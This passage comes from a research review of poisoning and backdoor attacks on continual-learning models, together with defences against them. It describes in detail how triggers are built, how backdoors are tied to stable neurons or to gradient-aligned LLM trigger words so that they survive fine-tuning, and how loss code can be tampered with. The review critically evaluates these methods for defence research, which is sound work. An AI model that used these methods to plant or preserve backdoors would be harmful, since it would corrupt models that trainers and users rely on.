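| Split MNIST | 5 only | 96.4 | 75.1 | 54 |

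The claim fails on permuted MNIST, where the model still got about 85% of the triggered images right when only one task was poisoned. On split MNIST it got 54% right, barely better than guessing between two digits, and poisoning more tasks made no difference.

Poisoning tasks 2 to 5 of permuted MNIST, rather than only 4 and 5, cut the implied accuracy on triggered images from 83% to 39%. Some of the early poison may have survived to the end of training, or the trigger may have transferred better to task 1 once the model had seen it on more kinds of scrambled image. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

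Umer and colleagues also noticed that on split MNIST the single-task attack did slightly more harm than the attack on all four tasks. They argue this is a real effect because a model can link the trigger to one false label more easily than to four. But the trigger worked no better in the single-task attack. The extra harm was about one point, and it came from the ordinary images, on which accuracy was two points lower.

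### An invisible trigger and more methods

In *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models*, Umer and Polikar (2021) replaced the square with a faint frame around the digit and extended the attack to SI, online EWC and deep generative replay (DGR). They also attacked a version of DGR that labels each generated image with the saved classifier's full set of probabilities instead of a single class. They poisoned 1% of every task after the first. On rotated MNIST, accuracy on task 1 images with the frame fell to between 10% and 12% for all five methods.

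The frame raises black pixels from 0 to 0.03, which a person can't see, but the total change to the network's input isn't small. In the 2022 version, the frame is five pixels wide and covers 460 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. It adds about 14 to the sum of the pixel values, while a 3×3 square adds at most 9.

*False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) gives the best support for the 1% claim. The attacker poisoned 1% of the last task's data and left earlier tasks clean. For the colour images of SVHN and CIFAR-10, the trigger was a framed copy of the image, added at 1% strength.

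| Benchmark | Scenario | Method | Task 1, clean run | Task 1 under attack, with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | EWC | 88 | 10 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | SI | 88 | 14 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | Online EWC | 87 | 11 |
| Rotated MNIST | Domain-incremental | DGR | 95 | 11 |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | DGR | 96 | 46 |
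| Split SVHN | Domain-incremental | DGR | 63 | 14 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | DGR | 81 | 40 |
| Rotated MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 73 | 8 |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 84 | 43 |

The attacker wanted every triggered image classified as the first class, so images that already belonged to that class carried no trigger. On rotated MNIST, 10% accuracy therefore means the trigger worked almost every time. On the two-class tasks, nearly all the remaining accuracy comes from untriggered images of the first class, so the figures of 14%, 40% and 46% can't be used to rank the attacks. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs given the attacker's label, was 98% for DGR on SVHN and 99% on CIFAR-10.

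So 1% of one task's data was enough on these benchmarks, but two features of the experiments made the attack easier. The first was the source of the poisoned images. Against EWC and SI, the attacker used images from the last task. Against generative replay, the attacker added the trigger to images from task 1 and hid them in the last task's data. Umer and Polikar explain that replayed images of the target task would otherwise act as a natural defence. Attacking generative replay this way therefore requires old data, and the poisoned images are easier to spot than "imperceptible" suggests. On split MNIST, they are 1s labelled 0 in a training set of 8s and 9s.

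This also makes false memory harder to distinguish from forgetting. In the later *PACOL* experiments, mislabelled task 1 images severely damaged DGR without any trigger, even when they made up only 1% of the last two tasks' data. Some similar damage may have occurred in the 2021 and 2022 experiments. Those papers report task 1 accuracy under attack only with the trigger, so they don't show that a replay learner kept its knowledge of ordinary task 1 images. The 2020 results do show that EWC kept this knowledge.

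The timing also helped the attacker, who in all three papers poisoned the last task, so no clean training followed. Umer and colleagues state that the model will not forget the misinformation over time, but they did not test this. They also attribute the weakness to EWC's protection of old knowledge, but they did not attack an unprotected network for comparison. Such a network would presumably learn a backdoor in its final task just as well.

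In *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues tested 11 continual learners in all three scenarios with an attacker who knew nothing about the models. They found that poisoning at any point in the sequence could ruin performance on any earlier or later task.

### Later training can wash a backdoor out

A model can forget a backdoor, just as it can forget other things it has learned. Images in later clean tasks don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't reinforce the link between the trigger and the false behaviour. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* that fine-tuning on fresh data progressively erases backdoors, and that a well-chosen learning rate speeds this up.

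A learner can forget a planted backdoor even when it uses a method designed to prevent forgetting. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, USENIX Security 2025) planted three standard backdoors in the first task of split CIFAR-10. The learner used learning without forgetting (LwF), which trains the network to keep giving its old predictions on new images. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three more tasks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*BadGCL*, 2026) saw the same decline over a sequence of 35 tasks in eight backdoor attacks on graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers that cite each other.

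The way these methods protect old knowledge suggests why. LwF preserves predictions on new images, none of which carry the trigger. Generative replay rehearses the backdoor only if the generator reproduces the trigger. EWC averages its importance values over all of a task's training images, so if 1% of them carry the trigger, a parameter that matters only for those images gets about a hundredth of the importance of one that matters equally for every image.

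A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the backdoor depends on one parameter $u$, which stands at 1 after the poisoned task. The next task's loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}u^2$, is lowest at 0, and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda I(u-1)^2$. Training ends at

$$u = \frac{\lambda I}{1+\lambda I}$$

If $\lambda I = 4$, $u$ ends at 0.8 and most of the backdoor survives. If the importance $I$ is a hundred times smaller, $\lambda I$ is 0.04, $u$ ends at about 0.04 and the backdoor is nearly gone. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last therefore has to tie it to parameters that are also important for the clean tasks.

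### Using methods against forgetting to preserve a backdoor

The same methods work for an attacker who controls training. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who trains and publishes a model, knowing that users will fine-tune it on clean data. The attacker poisoned 10% of the model's training data.

For an ordinary backdoor on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 14% at a learning rate of 0.005, and to 2% at 0.01. This fits the curvature formula for forgetting, since a higher learning rate tends to move the parameters further from the values at which the backdoor worked.

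Pham and colleagues reduced this loss by having the attacker first learn the backdoor with an optimizer designed to find flat minima, where changing the parameters raises the loss less. The attacker then continued training on clean data at a low learning rate, using a method such as EWC to preserve the backdoor. Attack success stayed at 100% after fine-tuning at either rate. With EWC but without the flat-minimum optimizer, it was 96% at the lower rate and 41% at the higher one.

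Guo and colleagues designed two attacks for a full sequence of tasks. Both go beyond data poisoning because the attacker changes the training process as well as the training data.

The Blind Task Backdoor acts during every task. The attacker tampers with the code that computes the loss, for instance in a public repository that the victim copies. During training, the altered code adds triggers to a small share of the images, mislabels them and adds their loss to the normal loss. The attacker never sees the data. A constraint keeps the loss on earlier tasks from rising by more than a set margin. Because the code can replant the backdoor in each task, the backdoor doesn't have to survive a long run of clean training.

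The Latent Task Backdoor has to survive later training. The attacker controls the training of one task, and all the others train normally. The backdoor must therefore sit in parameters that later training changes little, but the attacker can't see the later tasks. Guo and colleagues found that diagonal Fisher information, which EWC also uses to decide what to protect, is a good predictor of which parameters those will be. After the first task of split CIFAR-10, they compared 200 neurons that scored highly on it with 200 random ones. The random neurons' weights changed three to seven times as much during later tasks, depending on the measure. A backdoor tied to high-scoring neurons survived all five tasks, while one tied to random neurons failed from task 2.

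They tested both attacks on EWC, SI, LwF, DGR and two other continual-learning methods: XdG, which switches on a different set of neurons for each task, and A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation. The latent attack poisoned 5% of the first task's images, which is 1% of the images in a five-task stream. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean run: accuracy | One task attacked: success | One task attacked: accuracy | Every task attacked: success | Every task attacked: accuracy |
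| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SI | 81 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| EWC | 86 | 90 | 82 | 95 | 82 |
| XdG | 86 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 81 |
| LwF | 88 | 90 | 83 | 95 | 84 |
| DGR | 64 | 89 | 63 | 94 | 59 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 88 |

Across two networks and three benchmarks, the single-task attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time, nearly as often as the attack that intervenes in every task, which succeeded 85% to 99% of the time. When Guo and colleagues started the single-task attack at different points in the sequence, against EWC and A-GEM, its success rate fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. In a text-classification sequence of ten tasks, the longest they tried, the trigger was a baseball player's name. Success averaged 93% and ended at 85%.

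The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, which is too generous in places. On split MNIST with a small convolutional network, the single-task attack reduced EWC's clean accuracy from 100% to 91%. A trainer would probably notice a nine-point drop on such an easy benchmark. For the two replay methods on the same network, the paper reports an average gain of 0.6 points across the three benchmarks, but its own tables show an average loss of about 4 points. The design may make some loss unavoidable, since the neurons that stay stable are the ones the clean task relies on.

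It is also unclear how much of the persistence comes from the continual-learning methods. Regularization-based methods changed the network's parameters less than replay methods did, yet the single-task attack worked about equally well against both. Guo and colleagues used more neurons against the replay methods, which may have compensated for the larger parameter changes. Their tables also include no learner trained without a continual-learning method. Later work has used the attack to test defences, for instance *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026).

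### Making clean training reinforce the backdoor

Newer attacks try to make the same updates improve both the clean task and the backdoor. When two tasks have gradients that point in similar directions, a training step on one also helps the other, so training on the clean task can strengthen the backdoor.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models. The attacker chooses trigger words that align the two gradients, trains the backdoor into a model and then releases the model. With an ordinary trigger, the gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and attack success fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean data from the target task, sentiment classification. With the optimized trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and success stayed at 100%. After several rounds of fine-tuning, existing attacks lost 50%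 to 70% of their effectiveness, while the new one kept over 99%.

Alignment with one task's gradient may not hold when the model trains on a different task, because that task's gradient may point in a different direction. Cui and colleagues argue that the backdoor survives as long as the model still performs well on the original clean task. If so, replaying clean examples of that task would help preserve the backdoor, and they report that methods for reducing forgetting did make it more persistent.

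Li, Zhao and colleagues call this the persistence paradox. Their attack on graph networks aligns the gradients in a similar way and intervenes only in the first task, but during that task the attacker can read the model and alter its training. Pham, Guo, Cui and their colleagues also gave their attackers some control over training. The false-memory attacker had no such control and could change only 1% of the data. None of the three false-memory papers includes a clean task after the poisoning.

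## How much must the attacker know, and how far do the experiments reach?

Published attacks on continual learners differ widely in what the attacker must know and control, as the table shows. The learning blockers in *Catastrophic Learning* try to stop a model from learning either the poisoned task or a later one. Amnesia, by Sharshar and colleagues, targets the choice of examples to replay.

| Attack | Data from other tasks | Model weights | Tasks poisoned | What the attacker changes | Aimed at one task? |
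| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping | Yes | No | Two later tasks | Adds old images with wrong labels | Yes |
| PACOL | Yes | White-box version only | Two later tasks | Pixels | Yes |
| Noise generator | Yes | Yes | A later task | Pixels | Yes |
| BrainWash | No | Yes | One | Pixels | No |
| Poisoned generative replay | No | No | Each task as it arrives | Labels, and adds triggers | No |
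| False memory | Against generative replay only | No | One or more later tasks | Labels, and adds triggers | Yes, with the trigger |
| Learning blockers: swaps | A label or images from one task | No | One | All labels or all images | Yes |
| Learning blockers: pixel changes | Yes | Yes | One | Pixels | Yes |
| Amnesia | Labels and losses of stored examples | No | None | Which examples the learner replays | No |
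| Single-task poisoning | No | No | One | Image quality | No |

No attack in the table erases one chosen task without data from that task.

The attacker in Amnesia doesn't need the model's weights or the incoming data, but must control the software that picks examples for replay, so the attack suits an insider. The attacker must also keep the class mix of each replay batch close to that of the buffer, in case somebody audits it. In one version, the attacker could move at most a tenth of a batch from some classes to others, yet accuracy with plain exemplar replay on split CIFAR-10 still fell from 50% to 25%. This drop is surprisingly large, because with ten equally common classes the limit is only enough to drop one class and double another. The attacker also chooses which images of each class to replay, which an audit of the class mix would not detect, and this choice may account for much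 of the damage.

### One task's data and nothing else

The weakest attacker in the table comes from *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, which Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025 and published in 2026. They imagine a trainer who gets data from several suppliers, one of whom is malicious. The malicious supplier can't see the model or anyone else's data, and doesn't know when the trainer will use their data.

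Such an attacker has nothing to optimise the poison against. Pawlak and colleagues therefore used ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, noise, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression, which researchers normally use to test how trained classifiers cope with degraded images. The labels stay correct. The attacker corrupts every class in the task in the uniform attack, but only half of them in the "bait" attack.

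Suppose the task is to tell deer from dogs, and the attacker blurs every deer. The model can separate the two classes by sharpness, without learning what a deer looks like. If it is later given a sharp picture of a deer, it is likely to classify it as a dog. In one CIFAR-10 run, the attacked model almost never predicted the corrupted class and predicted the other class in that task far too often.

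The main experiments tested EWC and learning without forgetting (LwF) in the class-incremental scenario, with no stored examples. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker blurred images in the third task. They split CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten classes each, and the attacker blurred images in the fourth task. The uniform attack therefore changed 20% of the stream on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100, and the bait attack changed half as much.

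For comparison, the researchers blurred the same images and trained a network on all the classes together (joint training). The table shows the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, relative to a run on clean data.

| Training | Benchmark | Attack | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LwF | CIFAR-10 | Uniform | −10 | −3 | +2 | −3 |
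| LwF | CIFAR-10 | Bait | −8 | −19 | −14 | −15 |
| LwF | CIFAR-100 | Uniform | −16 | −13 | −1 | −10 |
| LwF | CIFAR-100 | Bait | −17 | −7 | −7 | −9 |
| EWC | CIFAR-10 | Uniform | −16 | +3 | +6 | 0 |
| EWC | CIFAR-10 | Bait | −3 | −8 | +1 | −3 |
| Joint | CIFAR-10 | Uniform | −94 | +1 | +1 | −18 |
| Joint | CIFAR-10 | Bait | −47 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Joint | CIFAR-100 | Uniform | −70 | +2 | +1 | −11 |
| Joint | CIFAR-100 | Bait | −35 | +1 | 0 | −6 |

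The bait attack on LwF did the most damage on CIFAR-10. It lowered final accuracy from 62% to 44% on earlier tasks and from 64% to 50% on later ones. The drop on later tasks isn't forgetting, because the model had not yet learned them when it trained on the poisoned data. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that the false shortcut it learned from the blur interfered with later learning.

The paper describes the bait attack as stronger than the uniform attack, although the bait attack changes half as many images. The table supports this for CIFAR-10, but the uniform attack did more harm to earlier tasks on CIFAR-100, and to both earlier and later tasks on tinyImageNet.

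The attack damages EWC much less, mainly because EWC's accuracy was already low. Without any attack, it scored 18% on CIFAR-10, about what a model would score by classifying one of the five tasks perfectly and getting everything else wrong. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy on earlier tasks ended within about a point of the clean run. The evidence that harm spreads to other tasks therefore comes mostly from LwF and a closely related method, learning without memorizing, which gave similar results.

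LwF may be especially exposed to this kind of poison, because it preserves old predictions only on the new task's images. If those images are all blurred, it protects the old behaviour on blurred images, which is not where the trainer needs it. Pawlak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one of their results fits it. When they made LwF's penalty ten times as strong, the bait attack's damage to earlier tasks on CIFAR-100 rose from 3 points to 7, while its damage to later tasks fell from 13 to 7. (A stronger penalty also preserves more old knowledge in the clean run, so the attacked model has more to lose.)

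These experiments also measure the damage after further clean training, which the BrainWash experiments did not. With the uniform attack on tinyImageNet, the gap between the clean and attacked models' accuracy on earlier tasks shrank from 19 points just after the poisoned task to 11 at the end. The attacked model did not recover, as its accuracy on those tasks fell from 21% to 13%, but the clean model's fell further, from 40% to 23%.

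### Is continual learning really worse off than joint training?

Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. The table supports this on one point, which is that blurring some classes in joint training did no harm to the others. A jointly trained network trains on sharp images of all the other classes throughout, which reinforces its ability to recognise them, whereas a continual learner without stored examples trains on the blurred task alone.

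But the results for the uniform attack are different when measured by overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, joint training lost 18 points across all tasks, while LwF, the continual learner, lost 3. On CIFAR-100, the losses were about equal. Only the bait attack hurt LwF more than it hurt joint training on both benchmarks.

The shortcut explains the difference between joint and continual training. In joint training, the uniformly blurred classes appear alongside sharp ones, so the network learns to use blur as a sign of the poisoned classes and fails on sharp pictures of them almost every time. In continual learning, every image in the poisoned task is blurred, so blur can't distinguish that task's classes and the model has to learn something about their shapes. Continual learning changes where the damage falls, which may matter more than the total damage to someone who depends on an earlier task.

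With a replay buffer of 2,000 examples, simple exemplar replay lost almost no accuracy on earlier or later tasks, but its accuracy on the uniformly poisoned task fell to zero on both benchmarks, much as in joint training. Pawlak and colleagues warn that the protection of other tasks is partly an artefact of their rules. The attacker can poison only one task, so every example in the buffer is clean when the poison arrives.

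### A whole task is easy to poison and hard to hide

In ordinary training, one supplier rarely provides more than a small part of the data. But someone who trains a model on deliveries one at a time may let one supplier provide all the data for a task, even if that data is only a tenth of the stream. Pawlak and colleagues point out that many existing defences look for a small minority of unusual examples. But when one supplier provides the whole task, the poisoned examples can be the majority.

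The attack also depends on how much of each targeted class is corrupted. On CIFAR-100, blurring every image in half of the task's classes did far more harm than blurring 80% of the images in those classes, although the poisoned share of the stream fell only from 5% to 4%. The remaining sharp images are presumably enough to stop the model from relying on blur. Severity mattered too. The mildest corruption slightly lowered accuracy on the poisoned task and had almost no effect on the other tasks.

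The attacker can't hide the attack much better by poisoning less. They have to deliver a batch in which whole classes are visibly damaged. Someone could probably spot the damage by opening a dozen pictures or by running a short program that measures the sharpness of each class. PACOL and BrainWash can work with much smaller changes, but only because their attackers know more.

As noted earlier, a validation set split from the same delivery can hide the damage from a check of accuracy. It doesn't stop anyone from looking at the data. (The detector that Pawlak and colleagues propose instead examines how training on a task changes the network.)

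A better argument for taking the attack seriously is that bad images need not look like an attack. A supplier with a cheap camera could deliver uniformly blurred pictures in good faith, and a trainer who noticed might accept them. This argument applies better to the uniform attack than to bait, since few accidents blur exactly half of the classes. Accidental blur could also harm a continual learner in the same way.

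### Attacks on tasks that have not arrived

*Catastrophic Learning*, from August 2026, claims to be the first study of attacks on a continual learner's ability to learn new tasks. Pawlak and colleagues had already measured harm to later tasks, and their attacker didn't need to know anything about those tasks. The attacker in *Catastrophic Learning* must know at least one label from another task. To carry out the attacks that alter pixels, the attacker must also have the model and know the learning method.

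The extra knowledge helps mainly in a crude attack. The attacker gives every image of one class the label of a class that the model will learn later. For example, the model trains on 2s labelled "9" before it trains on real 9s. Accuracy on the later class fell by up to 62 points on MNIST with iCaRL, and by up to 40 on CIFAR-10 with DER. Anyone who compared a few images with their labels would notice the attack.

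The subtler attacks on the next task were unreliable. In one, the attacker slightly altered images in one task so that, to the model, they resembled the next task's class. Over eight pairs of tasks, this left DER's accuracy on the next task essentially unchanged. It slightly lowered ER-ACE's accuracy in five pairs but raised it by more than 20 points in another, and it improved iCaRL's accuracy in five pairs. A second version pushed the images away from the next class instead. It lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points and raised it substantially in several cases. Each task contained a single class and the classes always came in the same order, so it isn't clear how much these results depend on the particular classes.

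### Small images and tidy tasks

Most of the attacks in this literature target image classifiers. These are usually small networks trained from scratch, the images are often 32 pixels wide or smaller, and a typical sequence has five to 20 tasks. The exceptions include the work on network traffic, linked documents and short texts described earlier, but most of that work concerns backdoors. No published experiment seems to run PACOL, BrainWash and single-task poisoning against the same learner, so nobody can yet say how much more damage an attacker can do with each additional piece of knowledge.

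Almost all of the experiments also divide the stream into separate tasks and tell the learner where each one ends. This helps the attacker, who can count on the model training on the poison in isolation. If a trainer mixed data from several suppliers, training would look more like the joint runs, in which blurring some classes left the others unharmed. It is unknown whether the optimised attacks would weaken in the same way.

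Large pretrained models might respond differently because continual learning often changes only a small part of them. Hu and Duan trained only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained vision transformer, an image model that had already learned general features from other data. They divided CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks and poisoned ten. Accuracy stayed steadier than in a small network they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the difference to the frozen features. This is weak evidence because the two runs used different datasets as well as different networks. Still, an attack like BrainWash works by altering the shared features, which it can't do if the trainer has frozen them.

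Freezing the features doesn't stop backdoors. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, attacked learners that keep a pretrained vision transformer fixed and train a pool of small inputs, called prompts, that steer it. The model picks the prompts that best match each image, and the attacker's trigger makes it pick the wrong ones. The five tasks covered 200 bird species, and the attacker supplied images for only one species, in the first task, without seeing the model or changing any labels.

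This attacker optimised the trigger on public images of other things and succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered inputs, while accuracy on inputs without the trigger stayed within half a percentage point of the unpoisoned run. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that a trigger made this way can sometimes work even on a model that never trained on the poison, so they changed the training objective to discourage that.

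Pawlak and colleagues present their attack as the first on a class-incremental learner by someone with one task's data and no access to the model, but this backdoor attacker had already met those conditions in 2024. The backdoor also lasted through later clean tasks although the attacker controlled only the data, whereas other long-lasting backdoors relied on some control over training.

Most of the closest work on language models studies the opposite problem. Cui and colleagues used the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 families to study a backdoor that the model fails to forget.

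*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) is closer to the attacks discussed here because it treats the loss of safety training during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting. Safety training corresponds to the target task, and the customer's fine-tuning data corresponds to the poisoned task. The paper reviews earlier studies which found that harmful examples can undo safety training and that even harmless-looking data may weaken it. These findings are good evidence that later data can erase one kind of earlier learning in a large model, but weaker evidence that it can erase ordinary skills. No one seems to have published an attack that makes a large language model lose a skill such as translation while it learns a series of other tasks.

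There also appears to be no published attack that makes a continual learner forget its earlier tasks in federated learning, where many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) uses catastrophic forgetting to poison a federated model with correctly labelled data, but that model does not learn a sequence of tasks.

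## Which defences have been tested, and how well do they work?

Researchers have tested far fewer defences for continual learners than attacks on them. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, Pawlak and colleagues wrote that existing defences for continual learners covered only backdoors, and that nobody had evaluated the standard defences against other kinds of poison in this setting. This is nearly true, though the *PACOL* paper did test some filters. A trainer can defend a model by filtering the data before training, limiting what the model learns from it, or checking the model afterwards.

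### Filtering out suspicious images

Liu and Ditzler tested four outlier filters against label flipping and PACOL. They poisoned 1% of one task's data and let each filter discard between 1% and 5% of that data. The L2-norm filter discards the images farthest from the average of their class. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data and discards what falls outside it. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and discards the images that are isolated after the fewest splits. The local outlier factor filter discards images whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours.

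The filters can compare images by their raw pixels or by their deep features (here, the activations in the second-to-last layer of a model trained on the first task). The table gives the percentage of poisoned images that each filter removed when it could discard 5% of the data. The rotated MNIST test used only 0s and 1s.

| Filter | Compares | Rotated MNIST: flipped labels | Rotated MNIST: PACOL | Split CIFAR-10: flipped labels | Split CIFAR-10: PACOL |
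| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L2 norm | Pixels | 98.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| L2 norm | Deep features | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class SVM | Pixels | 67.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 | 16.9 |
| One-class SVM | Deep features | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
| Isolation forest | Pixels | 76.7 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Isolation forest | Deep features | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |
| Local outlier factor | Pixels | 19.2 | 7.5 | 16.3 | 2.0 |
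| Local outlier factor | Deep features | 29.8 | 7.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |

A filter that discarded 5% of the images at random would catch about 5% of the poison. Most of the PACOL figures are close to that, so these filters barely work against PACOL. On split CIFAR-10, several filters did worse than chance, which means PACOL's images looked more typical than the clean ones.

The best result against label flipping came from the L2-norm filter, which caught nearly all the poisoned images when it discarded 5% of the data, but it also discarded about four clean images for every poisoned one. When it discarded only 1% of the data, the same amount as had been poisoned, it caught 59% of the flipped images and 1.6% of PACOL's. Another defence combined an isolation forest with t-SNE, a method that compresses images into a map where similar ones lie close together. At the same 1% limit, it caught 91% of the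 flipped images on rotated MNIST but only 1.5% on split CIFAR-10.

The only successful defence against PACOL was a one-class SVM on split CIFAR-10, which used deep features to catch 58% of the poison. But PACOL did the least damage on this benchmark. On rotated MNIST, where the attack did more harm, the same filter caught 18%.

Liu and Ditzler measured how much poison the filters removed, but not how much accuracy this preserved. Removing half of the poison would probably prevent less than half of the damage, because in their attack experiments with deep generative replay (DGR) on rotated MNIST, flipping labels at a 1% rate lowered accuracy on task 1 by 44 points, and tripling the poison increased the loss only to 71 points.

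None of these filters suits BrainWash or the blur attacks, because those attacks poison whole tasks or classes. The class average shifts with the poisoned examples, so none of them stands out from it.

### Filtering what the model replays

Kang and colleagues instead filtered the images that a poisoned generator produces for replay, using a version of the one-class SVM set to discard roughly 15%, 25% or 35% of them. On split MNIST, their attack had cut accuracy on past tasks to about 25%. The filter helped a little, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50%. It helped most when set to discard 25% of the images, which matched the share that the attacker had mislabelled. A real trainer wouldn't know that share.

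The same filter easily removed ordinary clean images with wrong labels. Kang and colleagues think it fails on replayed images because the noise left by the triggers makes the mislabelled ones harder to detect.

This test filters the generator's output, not its training data. A quarter of the images in that data had wrong labels, so a person who checked 20 of them would find about five. The attack may therefore be easiest to stop by having a person check a sample of the images before training.

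Another candidate is neural cleansing, which searches a trained classifier for a single pattern that turns every image into one class. Kang and colleagues found that it easily detected backdoors with a fixed trigger. They didn't test it against their own attack, because each trigger in that attack works on only one image, so there is no universal pattern to find. Their evidence comes from 2020 experiments by the inventors of this type of trigger.

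### Making the model harder to change

A trainer who uses a regularization-based method could defend against poisoning by raising the penalty strength, λ. The BrainWash experiments tested this on CIFAR-100 with EWC. The victim learned nine clean tasks and then a poisoned tenth, with λ fixed throughout each run. The runs covered several values of λ, which the attacker didn't know. The attack increased forgetting at all of them, including the value that worked best for the victim. Higher values weakened the attack slightly but made the model considerably worse overall.

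As in the one-parameter example, a penalty strong enough to cancel the poison's extra damage also suppresses most of the learning. The trainer doesn't know which task is poisoned, so they have to apply the penalty to every task, and the model learns much less from each one.

Pawlak and colleagues argue that a less plastic model is at lower risk, but in their results for learning without forgetting (LwF), the stronger penalty they tried protected later tasks while harming earlier ones.

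Stored examples protected the other tasks better. Besides ordinary exemplar replay, Pawlak and colleagues tested GDumb, which trains a fresh network on the buffer alone. With 2,000 stored examples from CIFAR-10, blurring all the images in one task cut GDumb's accuracy on that task from 68% to 1%, but accuracy on later tasks rose by 2 points. As with ordinary replay, the buffer was clean when the attack began. GDumb was also much less accurate than ordinary replay on clean data, averaging 20% on CIFAR-100 compared with 47% for replay with a buffer of the same size.

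### Drowning out the trigger

A trainer can also leave the poison in place and try to make it harmless. The doctoral dissertation *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (Umer, 2023) proposed such a defence against false-memory attacks, where the trigger is a pattern too faint for people to see. The trainer teaches the model a random but clearly visible pattern, which is meant to overpower the attacker's pattern so that the model classifies even triggered images correctly.

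Unlike filtering, this defence doesn't require the trainer to find the poisoned images. The trainer also doesn't need to know the target task, the attacker's chosen label, or the trigger's shape, size and position. In the journal version, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), the defence considerably improved the robustness of learners with generative and exemplar replay on variants of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

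The defence depends on the trigger being weaker than the decoy. Attackers keep triggers faint so that people won't notice them, but many deployed systems process inputs that nobody looks at, and a bold trigger would work just as well in those systems. Label flipping, PACOL and BrainWash use no trigger at test time, so they give the decoy no trigger to overpower.

### Saving the model, testing it and rolling back

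Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence for cases where a whole task may be poisoned. The trainer saves the model's weights before each new task, trains on the task, and then tests for signs of poison. If the test is positive, the trainer restores the saved weights and moves on to the next task.

The test asks how much training on the task changed the network's internal activations. The trainer runs the task's own images through the saved model and the new one, averages the activations in each layer, and measures the distance between the two averages. Call this distance $v_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. Adding up the distances from the first layer to the last gives a rising line, and poisoned tasks tend to produce a steeper one. The score is the angle β of the straight line between its first and last points. If the $n$ layers are spaced one unit apart, then

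$$\tan\beta = \frac{v_2 + v_3 + \dots + v_n}{n-1}$$

The angle is just another way of expressing the average change in activations over all layers after the first. If a clean task changes the activations in a four-layer network by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the last three changes average 0.4, which gives an angle of about 22 degrees. If a poisoned task changes the activations by 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, the last three changes average 1, and the angle is 45 degrees.

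To set the alarm threshold, the trainer picks one task near the start of the sequence, assumes it is clean, and trains on it several times from different random starting points. This gives a range of angles. The threshold can be the highest of these, or a lower value for a more sensitive alarm. The table shows how four thresholds performed on tasks from CIFAR-100.

| Threshold | Uniform attacks caught | Bait attacks caught | False alarms on clean tasks |
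| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest clean angle | 80% | 60% | 2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2% |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 9% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

A fifth, stricter threshold also caught 80% of the uniform attacks but at most 20% of the bait attacks. Bait attacks are harder to detect because they leave half of the classes alone.

Pawlak and colleagues report that 92% of the test tasks were clean and 8% poisoned, but their overall accuracy figures don't fit that split. The figures do fit a set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack. If those counts are right, the 2% false-alarm rate means that one clean task was flagged as poisoned, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 12%. They also compared thresholds on the same tasks they used to report the results, so the best threshold probably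 looks a little better than it is.

The alarm's usefulness depends heavily on the proportion of poisoned tasks. In a stream of 100 tasks with eight poisoned by bait, the 90th-percentile threshold would catch between five and six of them and raise about two false alarms. The 75th-percentile threshold would catch about six and raise 18 false alarms, so three quarters of the tasks it rejected would be clean.

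All the clean tasks came from the same dataset and had ten classes each, like the task used to set the threshold. Real tasks may differ much more. A model that moves from digits to clothing has to change a lot even without poisoning, and its score would probably rise. Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector only on image corruptions. PACOL alters a few percent of a task's images and might change the average activations very little, so the detector could well miss it.

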